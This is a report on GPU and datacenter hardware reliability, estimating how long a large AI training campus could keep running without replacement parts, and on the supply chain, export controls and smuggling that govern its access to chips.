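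Memory errors are harder to classify. Error-correcting circuits repair a single wrong bit but cannot repair some larger errors. When one of these occurs, the GPU stops the affected program and takes the damaged memory out of use, and it can usually continue after a restart. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable errors per H100 as per A100. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which may explain most of the difference.

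A GPU can replace damaged rows of memory with a limited number of spares. Lablup notes that eight replacements after uncorrectable errors in one memory bank trigger a warning that the GPU needs to be replaced. Repeated soft failures can therefore lead to a hard one, which an operator who only counts restarts will not anticipate.

Restarts also look more successful than they are when the same server fails repeatedly. Lablup analyzed ten GPU faults on a cluster of 63 servers and classified two as needing only a software restart, five a GPU reset and three a server reboot, so all ten would count as soft. But three of the ten occurred on the same server, on October 20, November 9 and November 29, 2025. Each reset returned the server to work without fixing the underlying problem.

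The one GPU replacement that Lablup describes was not among those ten faults. That GPU used up 254 spare memory rows over 55 days without triggering an error code, and then its server could no longer detect it. Interruption logs can therefore both overcount and undercount dead GPUs. To estimate how many spares a campus needs, an operator has to know how many GPUs its staff replaced.

A server can stay out of service even after its faulty hardware is replaced. After one repair on Lablup's cluster, the new hardware had no valid software license, so the server could not rejoin the others and training could not restart for hours. The operators later switched to licenses not tied to individual machines.

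### Errors that do not stop the job

Hardware sometimes keeps running but produces wrong results without any error signal, so training continues with bad numbers. This is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between brief faults, which cosmic radiation can cause, and permanent faults, which come from manufacturing defects or aging. A permanent fault may appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, which makes it hard to find.

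Computers store the numbers used in training with some bits for the digits and others for the scale, so one wrong bit in the scale can turn 3.141 into 3,248. When GPUs combine their results, one machine's bad number can spread to all the others.

Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent data corruption, and Tyagi and colleagues cite Google's estimate that such an event occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. The 2026 Meta job had 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical problems. That category is broader and detection has probably improved, so the higher count may not mean the hardware got worse. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

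Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent GPU faults in 7,664 small training runs. Most runs tolerated rare errors, but faults in certain circuits, combined with certain number formats, ruined training even at moderate error rates. They simulated only one defect at a time, so their results cannot show what happens when several bad GPUs contribute to the same job.

ByteDance found that Nvidia's standard diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of the GPUs responsible. When other tests don't find the fault, its engineers repeat part of the job on small groups of machines. For example, they might split 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four neighbors and find that the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 gives a wrong result. Only machine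 13 is in both groups, so the engineers remove it. This method works when a single machine is at fault, which ByteDance says is normally the case.

Other faulty machines give correct results but work too slowly. In synchronous training they hold up all the other GPUs, but they may not be counted as interruptions. Lablup cites one study in which slow machines affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35% on average. A second study found that slow workers wasted 10.4% of GPU hours, mainly because of uneven division of the work and pauses in the software. Replacing hardware would therefore fix only part of the problem.

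### Blackwell and newer systems

The Meta and ByteDance figures come from A100 and H100-class GPUs, which are one or two generations behind Blackwell. Lablup's cluster used 504 B200 GPUs, an early Blackwell model, and is the newest system with detailed public failure records. It had 17 failure events in 55 days, or about 4.9 per 1,000 server-days.

A closer count of the same period found 13 GPU hardware failures, or 17 per 100 GPU-years. That is almost twice Llama 3's figure for faulty GPUs and HBM, but it also includes faults in the links between GPUs, which were the most common type on this cluster. With only 13 failures to count, the true rate could be from about 9 to 29 per 100 GPU-years. The cluster was also new and its software immature, so the rate may fall as the operators fix early problems, as it did at Meta.

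No operator appears to have published comparable figures for the GB200 or Vera Rubin. A GB200 rack links 72 GPUs, compared with eight in the servers above, so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Some faults could therefore remove many more GPUs from a job at once. Liquid cooling might reduce failures by keeping chips at a steadier temperature, or it might add leaks and pump faults that air-cooled servers don't have. The older data cannot show which effect is larger.

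The following table converts the main results to common units and projects each rate to a synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server throughout. The sources define failures somewhat differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Job or cluster | Unexpected interruptions per 1,000 server-days | Interval at 100,000 GPUs | GPU and HBM events per 100 GPU-years | Effective training time |
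|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 992 A100s | 23 | 5 minutes | — | — |
| Meta's larger research cluster, about 16,000 A100s | 6.5 | 18 minutes | — | — |
| Meta's smaller research cluster, about 8,000 A100s | 2.3 | 49 minutes | — | — |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 3.8 | 30 minutes | 9 | Over 90% |
| Meta's 2026 job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes | 3 | 95–97% |
| ByteDance's three-month job, 9,600 GPUs | 1.4 | 80 minutes | — | Up to 97% |
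| Lablup's cluster, 504 B200s | 4.9 | 23 minutes | 17, including links between GPUs | — |

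## How long would a campus keep computing without replacement parts?

A campus that stopped receiving parts would probably keep most of its GPUs working for several years. If GPU and memory faults were as frequent as those that interrupted Meta's training jobs, 64% to 86% of the GPUs would still work after five years. To use all of these, technicians would have to move good GPUs out of broken servers, and the pumps, switches and power supplies would have to last too.

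### The decline curve

Suppose every working GPU has the same chance of dying in any given month, however old it is. If λ is the hard-failure rate per year and nobody repairs or replaces anything, the share of GPUs that still work after t years is

e^(−λt).

GPU and memory faults caused about 9 interruptions per 100 GPU-years in Meta's Llama 3 run and about 3 in its 2026 job on 32,000 GPUs. If each fault had permanently disabled a GPU, the annual loss rate λ would be 9% or 3%. A campus that started with 100,000 GPUs would have about 86,000 after five years at the lower rate and 64,000 at the higher one. It would lose half of them in 23 years at 3% and in just under eight years at 9%.

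In the first three months without replacement parts, the campus would lose 0.7% of its GPUs at the lower rate and 2.2% at the higher one, so a training job of that length could finish on slightly fewer machines.

Spares delay the decline. While they last, staff replace each dead GPU and the campus stays at full size. A pool of S spares for N working GPUs lasts

S ÷ (λ × N)

years. With 10,000 spares for 100,000 GPUs, that is three years and four months at 3%, or 13 months at 9%. The campus then follows the same curve as before, only later.

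| Working GPUs, out of 100,000 at the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 3%, no spares | 97,000 | 91,400 | 86,100 | 74,100 |
| λ = 3%, 10,000 spares | 100,000 | 100,000 | 95,100 | 81,900 |
| λ = 9%, no spares | 91,400 | 76,300 | 63,800 | 40,700 |
| λ = 9%, 10,000 spares | 100,000 | 84,400 | 70,500 | 44,900 |

To stay at full size for five years, the campus would need 15,000 spares at the lower rate and 45,000 at the higher one. Few operators would keep that many GPUs in storage. If the campus had room and power for them, it could install the 10,000 spares on the first day and run 110,000 GPUs. At 3% a year, 94,700 of those would still work after five years, almost the same as the 95,100 in the table. The operator would also have had the extra computing in the meantime.

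### Errors, dead GPUs and dead servers

λ should count only hard failures, which training reports rarely isolate because their authors care about how often the job stopped.

GPUs can log many errors without permanently failing. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois machine with 1,168 GPUs. Over 855 days, its 848 A40 and A100 GPUs logged 63,253 errors, or about 32 per GPU per year. Retries or resets cleared most of them. If every error had killed a GPU, half of the GPUs would have been dead in eight days. The most common type, a memory error that the GPU failed to contain, occurred 38,905 times on just four GPUs, with 99% on one of them. Uncorrectable double-bit memory errors affected only six GPUs, which staff probably replaced.

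Delta's availability also mostly reflects temporary faults. Cui and colleagues estimate that each GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, which means about seven minutes of downtime a day. They get this from an average of 67 hours between errors and 0.3 hours to recover:

67 ÷ (67 + 0.3) = 99.5%.

This assumes that every error puts a server out of action, which is pessimistic. The study also reports 5,700 server-hours lost to GPU downtime. Delta's 206 A40 and A100 servers could have run for a combined 4.2 million hours in that period, so the loss was 0.13% and true availability may have been closer to 99.9%.

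The study's best-known result, that large jobs need 5% to 20% more GPUs than they use, comes from a simulation of a month-long job on 800 GPUs, with a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour. The job needed 160 extra GPUs if recovery took 40 minutes and 40 if it took five minutes. These extra GPUs fill in only until the failed ones recover, so the pool is never used up. In the decline model, by contrast, each spare replaces a GPU that has failed permanently. A campus without deliveries would need enough GPUs for both purposes, so Delta's 20% can't be counted as several years' supply of replacements.

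IBM's records come closer to measuring hard failures, but they count failures by server, not by GPU. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes Vela, a cluster with thousands of GPUs. Over two years, an average of about 2% of its servers crashed each month, and as many as 5% did in the worst case. Each server used in Vela's training jobs contains eight GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the rate as 2% to 5% of servers a month, which makes the worst case look like part of the normal range.

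If each crash came from one dead GPU, 2% of servers crashing each month would mean 3 dead GPUs per 100 GPU-years, matching the lower rate in the table. The worst case would be 7.5. The real number was probably lower, because faulty memory modules and links between GPUs also crashed servers. The most common cause of crashes was the board that holds the GPUs.

But a campus that could not repair its servers might lose computing much faster than if it lost only one GPU at a time. When a board or a link between GPUs failed, IBM had to remove the whole server from the cluster, and in most cases the vendor fixed or replaced it. If the vendor stopped making repairs and IBM left every crashed server switched off, only 30% of the servers would still be running after five years, compared with 86% of the GPUs in the earlier example. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers as a buffer, which without repairs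 would run out in about five months at the average crash rate, or two months at the worst-case rate.

### Titan's faulty resistors

The longest detailed record of GPU lifetimes comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each server. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, an average of over five years for each GPU position in the machine.

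Oak Ridge had projected that Titan would have a failure every 24 hours, but at first it had one every seven days, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018). Even if each of those failures had destroyed a GPU, λ would have been only 0.3% a year. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day, a rate of 23% a year.

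If Oak Ridge had kept spares for 10% of the machine, or 1,869 GPUs, they would have lasted 36 years at the early rate but five months at the peak rate.

A resistor on the GPU's circuit board caused the problem. The manufacturer had used a type without protection against sulfur, so silver sulfide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the damage was permanent and could occur even in an idle GPU, as long as current was present. Use still seems to have made failures more likely, since Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a short research summary, reports a strong correlation between the two.

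Engineers could not easily repair the boards, and Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, so the first plan was to replace only some of the GPUs. Nvidia chose which ones to replace using a model based on age, location and exposure to heat, which was more than 90% accurate when failures peaked. Oak Ridge eventually obtained more replacements, some from old stock and others probably newly made, and had replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017. That total includes many GPUs that still worked when staff removed them.

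An isolated campus with the same defect could not have done this. Its spares might also have come from the same production run and contained the same resistor. Titan's shared faults went beyond the corroded resistor. Ostrouchov and colleagues describe three rounds of rework on the machine, two of them to fix the GPUs' mechanical assembly.

Heat largely determined which GPUs failed first. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and warmed as it rose past three stacked cages of GPUs, so the GPUs at the top ran hotter and failed sooner. In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads from the study's chart that more than 95% of GPUs in the coolest cage survived for three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in that cage's best-cooled positions and more than 60% in its hottest ones. Survival rates were lower in the top cage.

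The decline model fits the best-cooled GPUs well. A survival rate of 95% after three years gives a λ of 1.7% a year, which predicts 90% after six. The model badly underestimates failures in the hottest positions, where survival fell from 95% to 60% in the second three years, a failure rate of about 15% a year. The survival rates are rough readings from a chart, and the study had to adjust them for GPUs that staff removed while they still worked. Goedecke notes that he did not check how the study made this adjustment.

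If GPUs fail more often as they age, a forecast that assumes a constant failure rate will be nearly right after one year but could be far too high after ten. As an invented example, suppose λ starts at 3% and doubles every two years. The campus would still have 67% of its GPUs after five years and 7% after ten, compared with 86% and 74% if λ stayed at 3%. Meta measured failures in the Llama 3 job while the H100s were still young, so its data don't show whether their failure rate will rise with age.

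### Do AI GPUs last only three years?

People often claim that heavily used AI GPUs last three years at most. Goedecke traced this claim to a 2024 Tom's Hardware article, which quoted a tweet from Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. The tweet quoted an unnamed person, described as a principal architect for generative AI at Google, who thought that at constantly high utilization "the lifespan will be three years at most."

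The quotation probably comes from an interview by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Goedecke points out that paying insiders this way rewards them for sounding confident, and that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it. Later versions of the claim were even stronger, with a normal life of one to two years and three years only in the best conditions.

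If the failure rate λ were constant, it would have to be about 100% a year for only 5% of GPUs to survive three years. That is 11 times the Llama 3 figure, which already includes soft failures. The claim could be true if GPUs wore out suddenly in their third year, but many older chips are still in service.

Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs (its own AI chips) running at 100% utilization. The head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. In December 2025, CNN quoted Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as saying that GPUs the company shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization today" (Duffy, in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*).

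These statements show the chips can last well beyond three years, but not how many failed in the meantime. A company can also keep a server running for six years while replacing the GPUs inside. All three companies benefit if investors believe AI chips last a long time, because they can spread the cost over more years or sell more chips. The claims still deserve more weight than a secondhand remark from an unnamed source, because they are specific and the speakers are accountable for them.

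Supercomputers provide better evidence because their operators had less reason to overstate the hardware's reliability. Besides Titan, Goedecke cites Summit, Oak Ridge's next machine, which ran more than 27,000 V100 GPUs from 2018 to 2024. He found no sign that the laboratory ever had to replace them all. He also cites an anonymous comment about an academic cluster that lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years. That would put λ below 4%, though the comment is no easier to check than the tweet.

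David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told CNN that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with around 5% of ordinary processors. His GPU figure matches the one from the Llama 3 training job. CNN does not say where he got it, so it may come from that job and should not count as independent confirmation.

### Physical life and economic life

Part of the disagreement is about two kinds of lifespan. A GPU's physical life ends when it stops working, but its economic life can end sooner, when the owner would do better to replace it. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University told CNN that AI chips will probably break down after five to ten years but have an economic life of only three to five. Bader expects GPUs to be useful for training for 18 to 24 months, then for answering users' questions for about five more years. Three years is much more plausible as an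 economic life than as a physical one.

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Goedecke repeats an estimate that a B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. By that estimate, a campus limited by its power plant could get 2.5 times as much computing by replacing all its A100s with B100s. Similarly, Oak Ridge retired Titan, which could have kept running, because the money and maintenance effort were better spent on Summit.

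If nobody will sell the campus new chips, the alternative to an old GPU is an empty slot, so the old GPU is worth running as long as it produces more value than its electricity and upkeep cost. A cutoff would therefore make operators keep GPUs much longer than they do now, so current replacement schedules are a poor guide to how long a campus could keep computing.

The campus would still fall behind its competitors. If 86% of its GPUs still worked after five years, and a rival with the same amount of power had upgraded to chips that did 2.5 times as much computing per watt, the campus would have about a third of the rival's computing capacity. Most of that gap would come from missing the upgrade rather than from GPU failures.

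### The parts around the GPUs

A GPU is useful only if its power supply, network switch and coolant pump also work. If these parts fail independently and nobody replaces them, their failure rates simply add up, and the share of usable GPUs is

e^(−(λ_GPU + λ_power + λ_switch + λ_pump + …) × t).

The formula leaves out the number of GPUs that depend on each part because it doesn't change the average loss. A switch that serves 64 GPUs disables 64 times as many when it fails as a part that serves one, but the campus has only 1/64 as many of those switches. Shared parts do make the losses less even, so the campus may lose no GPUs for months and then 64 at once.

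If GPUs fail at 3% a year and failures in the parts around them disable another 7% a year (an invented figure), 61% of the GPUs will be usable after five years, compared with 86% if only the GPUs failed. Most of the unusable GPUs would be in working order but lack power, cooling or a network connection.

Some of these parts, such as optical transceivers, add very little to λ. With the 10 million hours between hard failures assumed on Borrill's industry slide, a transceiver's failure rate is about 0.09% a year. If a GPU depended on five of them, they would add only 0.4 percentage points.

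Moving or chemically active parts usually wear out sooner. Lead-acid backup batteries often last only three to five years, and lithium-ion ones perhaps ten or more. Without batteries to absorb a large training job's power swings, a campus with its own generators might have to run many small jobs whose power demands even out. Bearings in pumps and fans eventually fail, and capacitors in power supplies slowly dry out. Solid-state drives also wear as data is written to them, so frequent checkpoints use them up faster.

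A spare pump gives much less protection if technicians cannot replace the first pump when it fails. If each pump has a 10% failure rate per year, a single pump has a 61% chance of lasting five years, and the chance that at least one of two lasts that long is about 85%.

A failed supporting part may also slow a job without stopping it. On Vela, one training job on 768 GPUs suddenly took almost three times as long per step. Engineers checked all 96 servers and found one with a faulty power card. As a safeguard, that server had cut its GPUs' power from 400 watts to about 150, which slowed the other 95 servers. The job returned to full speed without that server. A campus with no spare power cards would therefore have lost about 1% of the job's GPUs, if its staff could find the faulty server.

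None of the worst outages on Delta came from a GPU. Cui and colleagues count eight system-wide outages: three from the network, two from the file system, two for maintenance and one from a tornado that made the power fluctuate.

An operator who expected a cutoff could stock these parts for a small fraction of the cost of 15,000 spare GPUs. The spare-pool formula applies to each type of part separately, so a campus that loses 10% of its pumps a year needs spares for half its pumps to last five years. It is harder to predict which parts will be needed. Nobody at Oak Ridge would have thought to keep thousands of spare resistors, and even those would have been little use without people to solder them onto the boards.

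### Salvage

Dead servers contain many working parts. Suppose a campus has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, and 3% of the GPUs die each year. If one dead GPU puts a whole server out of action, only about 3,800 servers will still work after five years. If technicians move good GPUs from broken servers into others, the 86,000 surviving GPUs can fill almost 10,800 servers, nearly three times as many.

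The real result would be somewhere in between. IBM's staff can replace the memory modules in a server, but they rely on the vendor for most GPU board failures. Moving a GPU from one board to another takes the right tools and a careful technician, who has to clean the contacts and reconnect the cooling. Servers built from mixed parts may also need matching firmware. Staff who couldn't send boards away for repair would have a strong reason to learn this work and many broken boards to practice on.

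Software can also keep a damaged server useful. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, describe a system that lets an AI service continue after it permanently loses a chip. The system is for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. If no other chip has a copy of the lost experts, the system can load them onto a different chip or do without them. With DeepSeek V3, losing 1/32 of the experts barely reduced accuracy. The service recovered in about 10 seconds, while a complete restart took 83 seconds.

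That system handles isolated failures of single chips, but it has not been shown to cope with several years of accumulated losses. A service that kept discarding experts would eventually give worse answers. An operator could avoid this by restarting the service on fewer chips every few months with all its experts restored, which would maintain quality but serve fewer users.

### Smaller jobs and slower chips

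Failures would disrupt large training jobs sooner than small ones. On Titan, some users switched to smaller jobs to try to avoid bad GPUs. Others reserved one or two extra servers and set their jobs to restart on them automatically.

Oak Ridge also changed how it assigned GPUs. After the replacements, Titan had 9,500 newer GPUs and 9,188 older ones. In Zimmer and colleagues' simplified example, one server a day fails among the newer GPUs and five a day among the older ones. A 4,000-GPU job would then run for an average of 57 hours between failures on newer GPUs alone, 18.5 hours on an even mixture, and 11 hours on older GPUs alone. The laboratory therefore gave large jobs priority on the newer GPUs and sent small jobs and jobs that needed no GPU to the older ones. In simulations, this increased large jobs' use of the reliable GPUs by 33%. An aging campus could likewise give its most important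 job priority on its most reliable GPUs, and keep that job running well after the average GPU had become unreliable.

Running chips more slowly might also help, since heat caused much of the damage on Titan. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can work at a lower voltage. In the ideal case, lowering clock speed and voltage by 20% each reduces power use, and therefore heat, to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level.

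Slowing the GPUs to keep them cooler is worthwhile only if the operator expects to go years without parts. Suppose the cooler chips fail at 4.5% a year instead of 9%, which is an optimistic guess. The slower campus would start with 20% less computing capacity than one running at full speed, overtake it after about five years, and take more than 11 years to match the total amount of computing done. An operator that wanted to finish a particular training run would therefore do better to keep its GPUs at full speed and accept more failures.

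## Where do replacement chips and parts come from, and can the supply be withheld?

A few companies could, within months, stop a campus from adding GPUs. Stopping it from replacing broken ones would be much harder, because it needs so few. A campus with 100,000 GPUs that loses 3% to 9% of them a year needs 3,000 to 9,000 replacements. The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites an estimate that American AI chips made in 2026 will provide as much computing as 6.89 million B300s, a recent Blackwell GPU. The campus would need at most 0.13% of that number. Smugglers have brought far more than 9,000 GPUs into China despite US export controls.

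### One GPU, from order to delivery

A replacement has to fit the server. A board of H200s can go into many servers built for H100s, but a Blackwell board cannot. If Nvidia has stopped making the model, as it had with Titan's K20X, the operator has to find old stock or used machines. For a current model, the supply chain is roughly as follows. The times are approximate and assume no other customer is ahead in the queue.

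| Step | Main suppliers | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | None for an existing model |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Three to four months |
| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Four to six months, partly in parallel |
| Advanced packaging and testing | TSMC, with Amkor (United States) and others for some products | One to two months |
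| Server assembly | Foxconn (Taiwan), Supermicro (United States) and many others | A few weeks |
| Delivery | Air-freight companies | Days |

Nvidia doesn't manufacture its GPUs, but it decides who can have them. In August 2025 it halted packaging, memory and assembly work on the H20, a GPU it had designed for China, by telling Amkor, Samsung and Foxconn to stop, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*.

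TSMC is the hardest manufacturer to replace. It had 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025 (Evertiq, *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share*, 2026). AI depends on TSMC even more than its market share suggests, because the market includes cheap, older kinds of chip that many companies can make.

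TSMC's most advanced production lines are full, so a new customer could wait a long time. Nvidia could still supply a campus's replacements from its existing allocation. Each B300 GPU contains two large dies (pieces of silicon), so if a wafer yields 50 good dies, 9,000 GPUs need only 360 wafers.

TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). TSMC already owns the machines it needs to make existing GPUs, so a refusal by ASML to sell new ones would mainly limit expansion. ASML could slow existing production by withholding service and spare parts.

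Packaging bonds the GPU's dies and the HBM stacks to a shared base that contains the wiring between them. Data center staff can't swap a dead HBM stack as they would an ordinary memory module, so a memory fault can mean that the campus needs a whole new GPU. Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* describes packaging capacity as a constraint as serious as wafer fabrication. Many more companies compete in server assembly, though they all need Nvidia's GPUs.

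These steps take about six months in total. At 2026 production rates, the equivalent of more than three million B300s would be in production at any time, so GPUs would keep coming out for months if TSMC stopped starting new wafers. If Nvidia refused to sell finished GPUs, the cutoff would take effect once server makers and dealers used up their stocks.

Chip plants also need materials whose supply is concentrated in a few places. They use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and most helium comes from the United States and Qatar. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, much of which comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the Spruce Pine mines in 2024, but they restarted within weeks, and stocks of quartz and crucibles kept chip production going.

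A supplier of helium or quartz would have little leverage over a single campus. Its product goes to plants that make chips for thousands of customers, so withholding it would hurt all of them and might not affect the targeted campus for months.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the part in shortest supply. SK hynix won about two-thirds of Nvidia's 2026 orders for HBM4, the generation used in Vera Rubin, according to industry sources in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint had forecast that SK hynix would have 54% of the whole HBM4 market, Samsung 28% and Micron 18%. Samsung has since said it expects its share of all HBM to match its share of ordinary memory, which was 39% in the second quarter.

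HBM uses the same basic technology as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in servers, so memory makers have to choose between them. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that all three companies favor HBM. Herald Business' *Surging demand and CXMT's explosive rise* gives forecasts that DRAM demand will grow 32.5% in 2026 and 34.4% in 2027, while supply grows 21.7% to 22.9% a year. If supply matched demand in 2025, it would cover only about 84% of demand in 2027. Elon Musk has claimed that demand is growing 200% a year, which is far above these forecasts and may describe the largest AI buyers better than the whole market.

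New factories will not help soon because they take at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, expects no real improvement in the balance between supply and demand before 2028. CIGI also mentions reports of hoarding, which protects the hoarders but worsens the shortage for everyone else.

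The shortage limits how many new GPUs each campus can get. It threatens replacements much less, because a large operator that orders hundreds of thousands of GPUs can keep a few thousand as spares. A small operator without a long-term contract could wait much longer for replacements.

### Transceivers, pumps and power supplies

Many companies make the other parts a campus needs. Optical transceivers come from InnoLight and Eoptolink in China, Coherent in the United States, and smaller makers. A US campus may therefore depend on Chinese suppliers, but it could buy from others if their transceivers work with its network switches. Fewer companies make the lasers inside the transceivers, so a laser shortage could affect several brands at once.

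Pumps are probably the hardest of these parts to withhold. Grundfos in Denmark, Wilo in Germany, Xylem in the United States and many others make them for water systems, factories and office buildings. A pump for a coolant distribution unit may have unusual fittings or control software, but a competent workshop could usually adapt another model. A stocked pump may arrive in days, while a large custom one may take months.

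The Taiwanese companies Delta Electronics and Lite-On are major suppliers of server power supplies, and several companies in Europe, the United States and Japan make the power transistors inside. A rack may accept only one design of power supply, so an operator that switches suppliers could need an adapter or a new power shelf. Large transformers also have several makers, but they often take two years or more to arrive. A campus that lost a transformer and had no spare could lose computing for a long time even if no supplier had refused to sell it a replacement.

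Dozens of companies would have to refuse to sell to a campus, and stop their dealers from reselling to it, to cut off all its pumps or power supplies. Nvidia would have to refuse the campus and stop its own customers from reselling to cut off new Nvidia GPUs. US attempts to keep GPUs out of China show how hard preventing resale is.

### What export controls did to China's supply

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules have changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rules that followed in January 2026 limited sales to half the number that went to US customers and put a 25% tariff on the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

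China's government then held up the deliveries because it wants companies to use Chinese chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites unnamed sources who say about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200s and related products to China and has not explained why. US policy is therefore no longer the only cause of China's shortage.

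Smuggling has replaced part of the lost supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing capacity equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported as diverted in indictments and the press, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each probably sells, and gives about 700,000. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

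Other evidence points to smuggling on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, but counts only the power used by the GPUs themselves. At Abilene's 2 kilowatts per GPU, which includes servers and networking, the total would be about 750,000 GPUs.

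Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that recent court cases involve less than half of one percent of controlled products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, so they are a poor measure of the total. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes a US case in which the defendants, who have not been convicted, allegedly deceived inspectors by using a hair dryer to peel labels off real Nvidia servers and sticking them on dummies.

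Chinese companies can also rent GPUs in other countries, which US rules generally allow. HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, based on an AFP report, describes customers in China using data centers in Malaysia and Thailand. How much computing power Chinese companies rent is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are offered for rent. Most of those serve other customers, so the figure is only a starting point for an upper limit on China's share. Rented GPUs are easier to withhold than smuggled ones because the data center's owner can close a customer's account in seconds.

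Despite these routes, the controls have probably left China with much less computing than its companies would have bought. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. American companies' larger budgets explain some of that gap, but prices suggest that demand in China far exceeds supply. Chinese sellers offer a B300 server for up to $3 million, compared with about $550,000 in the United States, according to 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*.

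Small leaks still make a big difference. An analyst at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would get 31 times as much computing capacity as China, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). IFP also assumes that smugglers take 4% of American production. If that 4% came out of the US share, the advantage would fall from 31 to about 13:

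(31 − 1.24) ÷ (1 + 1.24) ≈ 13.

China's own chips have not filled the gap. The Hudson Institute cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, but SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could make enough dies for millions of Huawei's processors. Both could be right, because a die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become a finished AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report* lists HBM as one of the main bottlenecks for Chinese manufacturers. Withholding memory may therefore have limited China's supply of AI chips more than withholding the means to make dies.

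### Repairs without the manufacturer

US rules bar Nvidia from repairing restricted GPUs in China or honoring their warranties, but other companies now repair them. About a dozen small firms do this work, mostly on H100s and A100s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* reports that one of them handles up to 500 GPUs a month and has a test room with 256 servers.
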